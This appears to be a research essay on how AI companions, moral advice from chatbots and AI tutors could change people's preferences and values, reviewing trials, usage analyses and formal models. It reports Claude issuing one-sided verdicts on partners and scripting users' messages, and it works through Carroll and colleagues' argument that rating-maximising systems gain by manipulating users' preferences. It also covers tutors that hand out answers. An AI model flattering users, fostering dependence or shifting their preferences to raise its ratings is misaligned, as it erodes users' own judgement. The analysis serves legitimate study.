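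Companies may have made their models friendlier without meaning to make anyone attached. They often train models on users' ratings of single conversations, and the friendly versions had their biggest advantage in the first session. A company that asked users again after a month would find that they cared much less about friendliness.

### Whether companions make people less lonely

Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in emotional or social health between people who used friendly and cold AI companions for four weeks. An improvement in either would have made it easy to justify wanting more of the companions. The groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, using scores that combined standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connectedness. The friendly versions did improve people's mood more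 during a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent better. The researchers did not randomly assign the groups in that comparison either.

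Kirk and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, that reports a benefit. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a conversation could relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a month later. The randomised part of Kirk's trial also compared friendly and cold versions of AI, so it couldn't detect any benefit that both provided.

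Averages may also hide differences between users. The think tank ISIS Malaysia concludes that the harms of AI companionship fall mainly on heavy users and people with little social support. It also links poor well-being to seeing chatbots as friends and confiding in them. These are associations, and they could partly reflect that people who are already unhappy have more to confide. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026), about 64% of the American adults who had used a chatbot said it had made no difference to how connected they felt, while 22% said it had made them feel less connected and 14% more connected.

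Even proof that AI companions reduce loneliness would not show how they affect the desire for human company. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it also prompts people to call friends. An AI that relieves it could remove a reason to call, or leave someone better able to do so.

### Choosing between an AI and a stranger

Kirk and colleagues asked about the desire for AI company, but people can want more AI company without wanting less human company. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to choose between AI and human company.

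In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both the AI and the human listeners had instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

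It would be natural to conclude that five minutes with an AI draws people away from humans. The choices that participants made before the conversation, which can be worked out from the group sizes in the paper, suggest otherwise:

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Another participant (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

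People tend to favour whichever partner they have just talked to, as Shi and colleagues say, but most of the gap comes from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. The changes are approximate, because the first question was about an experience people had just recalled and the second was about a future one. The study also had no group that answered both questions without a conversation in between.

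Fear of being judged helps to explain the result. Participants who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgemental than a person, by almost 2 points on a seven-point scale, but not more supportive. After talking to a human stranger for five minutes, people rated human listeners 1.2 points less judgemental than they had expected. Many had apparently avoided human company out of a fear that this short conversation greatly reduced.

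People did not rate human listeners higher overall. Those who had chosen a human and got one found the conversation less supportive than they had expected. Those who had chosen an AI and got one gave the highest ratings. People who had wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated the conversation no higher than people who had talked to a human. The AI's messages scored as equally empathetic in an automated rating whether or not people had chosen the AI, so the difference between the two groups who talked to an AI was probably in how they received the messages.

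The main limitation is that the human was a stranger. When Maria has a bad day at work, she usually chooses between a chatbot and her partner, who knows her boss's name and heard about the last bad day. Someone close to her can offer much more than a stranger, but she also has more to lose if that person thinks badly of her.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a longer trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues: an AI, a human or both. This time, the human option was not limited to strangers.

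Overall, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about:

| Topic of conversation | Would choose an AI (start → end) | Would choose a human (start → end) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

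Using an AI every day was not enough by itself to change people's preferences. Shi and colleagues say in their summary that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. But the open-ended group also became clearly more willing to choose an AI, even though only about a tenth of its conversations were about emotional support. This group is closest to ordinary use, in which a request for practical help can lead to a personal conversation. The share choosing a human fell by a statistically clear amount only in the group with personal topics.

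This is the most direct evidence that talking to an AI can reduce people's desire for human company, at least for one purpose. It is fairly convincing because the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same questions. The groups started from different levels, but the analysis adjusted for each person's initial answer about AI.

The size of the effect is less certain. The final analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others dropped out, missed surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked confiding in an AI may have been more likely to quit, which would make the shift look larger than it was. The trial also recorded whom people said they would turn to, not whom they actually turned to. After a month of personal conversations with the chatbot, 72% still said they would choose a human.

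In the trial, people were more likely to prefer AI at the end if their AI had more often validated their feelings or expressed affection or empathy, or if they had shared more of their problems. The researchers didn't vary these behaviours at random, and a user who was already warming to the AI would probably have told it more and received more sympathy in return.

### Is a preference for a chatbot a change in values?

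One could accept all of these results and still deny that anyone's values changed. Maria may come to prefer telling a chatbot about her day because she wants to talk at midnight, when her friends are asleep. She would still go to help a friend who needed her the next morning. She has learned that the chatbot is useful for talking late at night, as she might learn that a new café is good for working in.

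This objection seems right about the trials so far. A value guides choices across many situations, but Shi and colleagues report a shift in only one, talking about personal issues. After five minutes with an AI, participants also believed it was more supportive and less judgemental than they had thought before. Someone who learns that an option is better than they had thought will choose it more often, even if they want the same things from it.

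The trials also measured only where people would go to receive support, while the social values in Schwartz's circle include being dependable and caring for people close to one, which are about giving it. A person could take every problem to a chatbot and still drive across town to help a friend move house. If AI companions changed people's values, the clearest sign would be that people minded less about letting a friend down or were less willing to give something up for one.

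But preferences and values may not stay separate over the years. Apart from upbringing, people acquire many of their values from what they repeatedly do, and whom they confide in is a large part of a friendship. Kanwal and Tran's evidence that people come to like an option more after choosing it also supports this possibility. Kirk and colleagues also found that people with a friendly version of the AI placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale, though on average they still saw it as more of a tool. Someone who uses the word "friend" for something that never needs anything from them might gradually come to mean less by it, and value questionnaires would probably miss that change.

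### From less practice to less regard

For the preference to become a change in values, something like this would have to happen. People would turn to an AI for some of what they used to get from friends, and so see those friends less or share less with them. With less practice, they would find friendship harder and less rewarding, and eventually come to think it matters less. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested this whole sequence, but there is some evidence about each part.

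The first step requires AI to replace human contact, not just add to it. Shi and colleagues' month-long trial suggests some replacement, at least in what people said they would do. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a friendly AI did not measurably change social health, which included how connected people were to friends and family. Americans aged 18 to 34 also spent about as much time with friends in 2025 as in 2004, an average of 11.2 hours a week compared with 11.4, according to a Gallup poll reported by the journalist Hannah Nightingale. But an average could hide a fall among heavy users of AI companions, and people can spend as many hours together while confiding in each other less.

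If AI did replace some human contact, people might lose confidence in dealing with each other. Shi and colleagues' short experiments give this some indirect support. Participants expected strangers to be more judgemental than they turned out to be, and those who talked only to an AI had no chance to learn this. A regular user of AI companions could keep the same mistaken fear for years. Friends who confide in chatbots also give each other fewer chances to practise listening. But the effect of a single conversation with a stranger suggests that people could regain some of this confidence quickly. Some people also use AI to prepare for human company, including teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who reported using it to practise conversation.

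The habit of using an AI companion may also spread to other chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their view of it had moved close to their view of their own companion. The study had no comparison group of people without companions, so part of this shift may have come from getting used to the chatbot. But if people carry their expectations from one chatbot to the next, those who give up a particular app would not necessarily return to their friends.

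The last step, that people with less practice at human company come to value it less, is the most doubtful. A survey by AARP (2025), an American organisation for older people, found that adults had fewer close friends than five years earlier and saw them less often in person, yet 95% said friends were essential to a happy and healthy life. That question is a weak test, because it's easy to agree without having to rank friendship against a career or a quiet evening at home. Still, the survey provides no evidence that people value friendship less when they have less of it.

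Inglehart's theory would predict the opposite, because he argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce. If friends become harder to find, people should value them more. AI companions could upset that prediction by making company feel plentiful. Someone with few friends might not feel that anything is missing if they have an attentive chatbot, and so might not try to make more friends. To find out, researchers would need to follow people for much longer than a month and record what they do for their friends as well as whom they confide in.

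## Why do people hand moral judgement to AI, and why can training reward it?

People ask AI systems whether they behaved badly, whether a partner is treating them fairly and what they should do next. Many accept the answer with little argument and rate the conversation highly. A company that trains its AI on such ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgement. The evidence that people do this is fairly good, but the evidence about training is more mixed, and hardly anyone has measured whether deferring to AI changes what people value.

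### Advice that seems good enough

Someone given advice by a friend might think over the reasons and come to agree with them, or might adopt the friend's conclusion because the friend said so. Philosophers call the second response deference. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain on how people respond to moral advice from an AI.

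The dilemmas were ordinary. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others from a philosopher with a PhD. They trusted the philosopher more, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how closely their answers followed the advice.

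In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI for help with other problems. For half of them, the researchers had secretly instructed it to give useless advice. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance. People rated this version far lower, yet its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from the other version.

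In the third experiment, with 663 people, the AI always recommended the more selfish option, but the reasons it gave varied. One group read sensible reasons, another read only a restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation with only a restatement moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and follow it if it seems good enough.

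That conclusion may be too strong for dilemmas this simple. Anyone can see why $300 is better than $200, so a recommendation without reasons may have prompted people to supply their own. Reasons might matter more in a harder case, where the AI could raise something the person had missed.

### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do outside experiments. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

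The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. An AI could contribute to each of these, as Maria's job offer illustrates:

| Kind of distortion | How it could happen to Maria | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
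| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | The AI confirms, on no evidence, that her partner wants to hold her back | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The AI tells her that her career should come first, and she takes its word for it | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | The AI writes a message ending the relationship, and she sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

To get these rates, the researchers had one version of Claude filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. For value judgements, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion counted as mild, and systematically leaving moral judgement to it counted as severe. Claude also grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

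The rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as severe would count as agreement. The first step also dropped about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through.

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential for value judgement distortion. Mild cases of each kind of distortion were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Cases were more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

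In some conversations about romance, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner loved them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, though it had heard only one side. Some of these conversations ran to 200 exchanges. In other cases, it assigned percentages of blame. It also wrote the exact text of romantic messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users then returned for the next message. A few people relied on it for almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first.

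Anthropic stresses in its summary of the study that Claude did not push people into handing over their judgement. Users asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude provided them. This pattern partly reflects the study's definitions, which counted a conversation towards value judgement distortion when the user left moral questions to the AI. But it also fits the experiments by Landes and colleagues, in which people went along with advice that had no obvious faults.

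Some people may also have had nobody else to ask. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's human support had collapsed. All three kinds of distortion potential became more common as users' reliance, distress or emotional attachment to Claude increased.

### Potential harm and actual harm

Most of the study's figures describe what a conversation could lead to. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which can do harm but usually doesn't. Someone who regularly asks Claude whether they have been fair to their sister, and gets sensible answers, could still count as a moderate case.

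The researchers looked for signs of actual harm within the same conversation. Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives came back regretting it, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These are the clearest cases of people deciding that an AI had led them away from what they cared about, but a person may disown a message only because it was badly received. The count of these cases is probably still too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

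The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in the main sample. They reasonably warn that people whose judgement has shifted may not notice, just as people can lose themselves in a relationship for years. The study is good evidence that people delegate moral judgement to AI, but it isn't evidence that doing so changed their values. The researchers analysed each conversation on its own, while a change in values would show up only over many.

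It is also unclear whether people are handing over more than they used to. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at roughly the same time, but they can't be the only cause because the rise took months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated ones. A general shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within those topics.

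### How approval could reward deference

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made value judgements or acted against their own values. It stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them. A rating given in the moment can therefore reward a reply that the user later regrets.

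Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that helped them think the question through for themselves, a gap in the comparison that the researchers acknowledge.

Developers commonly use human ratings in training, so approval could reinforce deference. In a simplified example, suppose Maria asks whether she is wrong to want the job in another city.

1. The AI writes several replies. One gives a verdict, that she is right and her partner is being selfish. Another asks what she would miss most in each case.
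2. People choose the reply they prefer as soon as they have read it. Say 60% choose the verdict, because it is reassuring and settles the matter.
3. The developer trains a preference model, a second model that predicts people's choices by giving each reply a score. It learns to score verdicts higher.
4. The developer trains the AI to write replies that score well, so it gives more verdicts.

The last step can turn a modest majority into a near-universal habit. A simple way to apply a preference model is to have the AI write N replies and keep the one with the highest score. If half of all replies are verdicts, and verdicts always score higher, the share of verdicts among the replies kept is

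1 − (1/2)^N.

That is 75% for two replies and 99.6% for eight. The 40% of people who preferred the question would almost always get a verdict too. Users might then get used to verdicts and ask for more of them, similar to how people in Shi and colleagues' trial became more willing to take personal problems to an AI after a month of doing so.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a real preference model has this effect. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an AI, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a better one was available. But the share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the selection became stronger, so this model did not consistently favour verdicts like the one in the example.

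So standard training might neither worsen deference much nor correct it. The AI that judged the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden an effect in either direction. Developers train on written principles and artificial examples as well as human ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest building preference models that explicitly reward supporting the user's own judgement.

### When a system can change its own score

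Training of this kind treats people's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if an AI can change them.

They start from a standard model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of possible states of the world, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the way of acting that gives the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues' version, the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers whatever affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward at each step becomes R_θ, and the rule for what happens next becomes

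T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a),

the probability of each new world state s and cognitive state θ after action a. One action can therefore change both the world and how the person will judge it.

Suppose someone rates an evening with friends 5 and an evening with an AI 3. An app nudges them to spend every evening with the AI, and after a month they rate friends 2 and the AI 8. Without the nudging, they would have gone on seeing friends and their ratings would have stayed the same. To keep the sums simple, assume that the ratings change all at once after 30 evenings. Over 90 evenings, the totals are:

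| Ratings used to judge | 90 evenings with friends | 90 evenings with the AI, after nudging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings at the time | 90 × 5 = 450 | 30 × 3 + 60 × 8 = 570 |
| Original ratings | 90 × 5 = 450 | 90 × 3 = 270 |
| Ratings after the change | 90 × 2 = 180 | 90 × 8 = 720 |

A system that maximises satisfaction as reported at the time will nudge, because 8 is higher than 5 and the later evenings make up for the poor first month. Nudging is a much worse choice by the person's original ratings, but an excellent one by their new ratings.

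The result depends on how far ahead the system plans. Nudging loses 2 points an evening for 30 evenings and then gains 3 points an evening, so it breaks even after 50 evenings. A system that planned only 40 evenings ahead would not nudge the person. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two sets of ratings, where people who change from the first set to the second cannot change back. If people's average reward after the change is higher than the best they could have without it, a system that maximises the ratings people give at the time and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

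Shortening the system's time horizon solves only part of the problem. Clickbait is rewarded immediately but loses people's trust later, so a system trained on longer-term results may avoid it. A chatbot trained on one reply at a time isn't rewarded for planning a month of nudging, but it can still learn to flatter. The example is closer to a recommendation system trained to keep people engaged over a long period.

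We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence was bad. Suppose the person rates an evening of television 5 and choir practice 3, and after a month of encouragement rates them 2 and 8. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would be glad of the encouragement. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own examples, so deciding which ratings to use to judge the change takes a moral argument as well as a formal model. The ratings could also change without any change in values, since θ includes beliefs.

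### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a developer might give such a system:

| What the system aims for | Main problem |
| --- | --- |
| High ratings at the time | Rewards making people easier to please |
| High ratings by the person's final standards | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| High ratings by the person's original standards | Can hold people to what they first wanted |
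| High ratings by the standards people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those standards, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| High ratings at the time, without altering how people's standards develop | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| A high rating for the next step only | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
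| High ratings by one set of standards chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the standards |
| Results that the person would prefer to inaction under every standard they could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the objective based on final standards, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. In the app example, this objective gives nudging the higher score, 720 to 450.

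Using the original standards would prevent that, but it risks lock-in, where values stop changing even when people have reason to revise them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what a user called Charlie wanted at the start. If Charlie at first endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them.

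All eight objectives either risked unwanted influence or were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only option. The examples are tiny and assume that the system knows exactly how people will change. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often real systems fail. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should count. Kanwal and Tran later proposed that developers govern how AI changes preferences over time, instead of treating any one set of preferences as the target.

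### Losing the skill of moral judgement

Even an AI that gives good advice might leave people worse at making moral judgements themselves. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defines it as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

Vallor compares the loss of moral skill to what happened to machinists and artisans when automation made their skills less valuable. She argues that good character depends on moral skills, which people develop by using them. "We acquire virtues by doing," she writes in a passage quoted in the magazine Comment. Someone who always asks a chatbot whether a friend has reason to be hurt gets less practice at noticing this themselves and working out what to do about it. Vallor doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, since technology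 could also help people develop moral skills.

If she is right, deference could weaken a value without changing how highly people rank it. Maria might still rank fairness highly in a questionnaire but become slower to recognise when she is being unfair. She would also be less able to tell when the chatbot was wrong, which would make her more dependent on it.

There is little evidence on whether this happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most work on moral deskilling is conceptual. It mentions one classroom study that found a modest effect of AI on students' development, consistent with AI replacing human contact and reflection.

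People have also lost many skills without much harm. Few can navigate by the stars, and calculators have made many people slower at mental arithmetic. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts calculators, which are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill, with language models, which still make mistakes and could weaken several connected abilities at once, including judgement and critical reasoning. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to live by their values. Moral judgement seems to be such a skill.

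### When deferring is reasonable

Many philosophers object to taking moral conclusions on trust. Landes and colleagues list several of their reasons, including that it limits moral growth and is untrue to oneself. In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch defends the practice. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose Maria gets a certain kind of hard case right 70% of the time and an adviser gets it right 90% of the time. If she relies on her own judgement instead of the adviser's, she triples her risk of wronging somebody, from 10% to 30%, and it would be odd to call that a virtue. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required.

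He also explains why deference still seems suspect. People hope that someone visiting a sick friend goes because the friend is lonely. A person who goes because an adviser said it was right does the same good deed, but with less feeling for the friend. This may be the more serious worry for values, because an AI could improve how people behave while they come to care less about those they help. No experiment has tested this.

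Enoch's argument applies only if there is good reason to think that the adviser judges better. Landes and colleagues cite research in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more thoughtful and correct than an expert's, but such ratings only measure how good the advice seems. In their second experiment, people followed an AI that had just given them absurd answers, so they were probably not choosing the better judge. A chatbot asked about a quarrel also usually gets only one person's account of it.

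The argument also fits some questions better than others. An adviser might well know better than Maria whether breaking a particular promise would be wrong. But whether she should take the job depends partly on how much she cares about her career and her relationship, and a chatbot knows only what she tells it about those.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) offers a compromise for expert questions, in which people treat an AI's answer as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. The paper argues this keeps people thinking and so helps preserve their expertise. If Maria applied this to moral advice, she could give the chatbot's verdict considerable weight, particularly if the chatbot had been right before, but she would still ask what her partner thinks and whether the reasons make sense to her.

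## What could automated education do to the values of the next generation?

Children are still forming, partly at school, the values that adults already use to judge a chatbot's verdict. AI teaching could change what children come to care about, probably more by replacing some of their contact with teachers and classmates than by what it tells them about right and wrong. So far, the case for this rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Pupils use AI a great deal, but mostly alongside human teachers, and no known long trial of AI tutors has measured values instead of test scores.

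### What schools teach without a lesson plan

Education researchers use the term "hidden curriculum" for what pupils learn from how a school runs, rather than from what it sets out to teach. A child who shares a teacher with 29 others gets years of practice at waiting their turn. Pupils learn from their marks whether effort counts or only correct answers do. When two children break the same rule, they draw conclusions about authority and fairness from whether they get the same punishment. At break, pupils learn what happens to someone who tells on a friend.

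The hidden curriculum includes several of Schwartz's values, including following rules, achievement, being dependable and concern for justice. But a school can also teach students that obedience is rewarded more than curiosity, or that nobody stops a popular bully, so losing part of the hidden curriculum would not always be bad.

People who want to limit AI in schools often raise similar concerns. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that children need to build relationships with their teachers, learn alongside their peers and "wrestle with tough problems on their own" (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). Dylan Arena of the textbook publisher McGraw Hill worries that chatbots won't challenge pupils properly and will discourage them from learning social skills (Fortune, 2025).

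### How much AI already teaches

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, first included questions about AI in 2025. In OECD member countries, 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, while 14% never or almost never used AI for schoolwork. The share who never or almost never used it was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports that 92% of the 1,200 people aged 12 to 19 surveyed in Germany had used AI. Of those users, 47% had used it in school or lessons, which is about 43% of everyone surveyed.

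Children may also confide in the same chatbot that helps them with schoolwork. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that four out of five teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork and companionship.

Little of this is automated education in the full sense, with an AI doing much of the teaching. A teenager who has a chatbot summarise a novel still discusses it in a class with a human teacher. Some cities want humans to keep doing the teaching. New York has suspended the use of generative AI by pupils up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, which affects nearly 600,000 children, according to the New York City Mayor's Office. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that Los Angeles then banned AI on school devices for the year, and that candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge to demand a three-year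 moratorium. The New York and Los Angeles restrictions don't stop children from using chatbots at home.

### A teacher with endless patience

An AI tutor doesn't get tired and has no other pupils waiting, which could be a relief for a child who is afraid of looking stupid. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes interviews with computer science students about tutors they perceived as human or AI. Five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human, though some students found this pressure motivating. Four said the human motivated them more. One student reacted to the AI's greeting with "let's just get onto the problem" but was drawn in by the human's greeting.

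These are small numbers, and the students were not young children, but the results suggest why it could matter who does the teaching. Praise means more from someone who might have withheld it. A pupil who hasn't done the reading for a human teacher has let somebody down, while wasting an AI tutor's time harms nobody. A child could learn algebra well from an AI tutor but get much less practice at noticing that other people's attention is limited.

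The PISA data don't clearly show that pupils who use AI ask for help less, as might be expected if AI were replacing people in their lives. According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, students who didn't use AI for particular tasks, such as summarising a text, reported more help-seeking than those who used it occasionally. But students who used it weekly or daily "to help me learn" reported more help-seeking than non-users. Daily users were also more curious than occasional ones. These are only correlations. Curious pupils may be quicker to try a chatbot, and some pupils may count asking it as seeking help.

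### Tutors that give way

A good teacher sometimes withholds the answer. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation to see whether it works, while a bad one would say that x is 5 and write out the solution. The bad tutor's reply is correct, but it takes away the student's reason to think.

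Hazra and colleagues tested 11 language models as tutors in maths, physics and chemistry. One category of harm covered students trusting the AI's authority too much, depending on it, or becoming emotionally attached to it. The models gave harmful replies of this kind in 17.7% of single exchanges and 77.8% of conversations lasting five to eight turns. The researchers designed the student's messages to provoke failures and made them gradually more insistent in the long conversations, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The two tests also used different questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole rise.

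The models explained things clearly but hardly ever challenged the student. Some also gave away answers in up to 38% of single replies. A child with a tutor like that might learn to deal with hard problems by continuing to ask for the answer.

Developers can train an AI tutor to behave differently. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial in which Google and the maths platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors praised LearnLM's draft questions for making pupils reflect. Pupils who had its support solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, while pupils who had human tutors alone solved 60.7%. The trial shows an AI can help pupils think about maths, but it did not test whether they came to value effort more.

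### One set of views for millions of pupils

A child meets dozens of teachers over a school career, and they disagree about what matters. One may care about neat work and another about bold ideas. If millions of pupils had the same AI tutor, they would all get the same emphasis, provided the model has consistent leanings at all.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. To find out what human experts think, Autenrieth first had 23 of them rate the importance of 48 principles for AI in education. The principles came from a workshop and were grouped into eight dimensions, and the experts rated each principle from 1 to 9. In the first round, they agreed on 29 of the 48, including all seven about how people learn but none of the four about emotions. They then saw the group's ratings and reconsidered the disputed principles.

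Autenrieth then turned each principle into three classroom scenarios, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. This made 144 scenarios and 10,296 possible pairs. GPT-5.1 had to choose one scenario from each pair ten times, with the order reversed in half of the trials.

If it preferred A to B and B to C, it almost always preferred A to C. Only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen sets of three broke this rule, whereas random answers would break it about a quarter of the time. Autenrieth also gave each scenario x an average utility μ(x), a score for how strongly the model favours it, and a variance σ²(x), for how much that score fluctuates. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

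Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores one point higher than y and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The fitted scores correctly predicted the preferred scenario in 92.8% of pairs.

The highest score, +6.62, went to adapting material automatically for a pupil with poor sight. Asking pupils what patterns they notice scored +5.07. Sorting students by performance scored −6.33, and presenting Western culture as superior came last at −9.65. On the whole, GPT-5.1's choices matched the principles on which the experts agreed. It also took positions where they were divided:

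| Disputed question | Experts | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should an AI give emotional support? | 5.9% said directly, 47.1% said it should refer the pupil to a person, 47.1% said both have their place | Scenarios about emotions won 60% of their comparisons, more than any other dimension |
| Should an AI pass on values or stay neutral? | 29.4% preferred passing on values, 17.6% neutrality, 52.9% wanted both | Gave false balance a score of −6.28 |

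The consistency is less impressive than it looks, because a third of the scenarios went against principles that most educators accept, and a model that could only tell good practice from bad would answer most pairs consistently. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret, because it averages over scenarios for and against emotional support. The figure could be high because the bad scenarios in that group were milder than those in other groups, such as praising Western superiority. And a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer "it depends", which is what nearly half the experts said about emotional support.

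The study covered one model, in German, and did not observe it teaching. Still, the model's strong rejection of false balance is a position, and a school that uses such a model as a tutor may also be adopting its leanings. Many parents would welcome those leanings, but others might not. The experts have leanings too. When asked to rank four profiles of what school performance should mean, none of them put the achievement-oriented profile first, and 82% put it last. Families who pay for extra exam coaching may disagree with that ranking.

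### Who controls the emphasis

A model's leanings might be an accident of training, but whoever controls a widely used tutor could also choose them. *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, an essay in the conservative magazine The American Mind, argues that a tutor could shape a child's outlook through word choice, emphasis and omission, without openly preaching. For example, a history tutor might say only true things about a strike but always describe the violence before the causes. Parents can check a textbook, but they can't read every conversation a model might have with their child.

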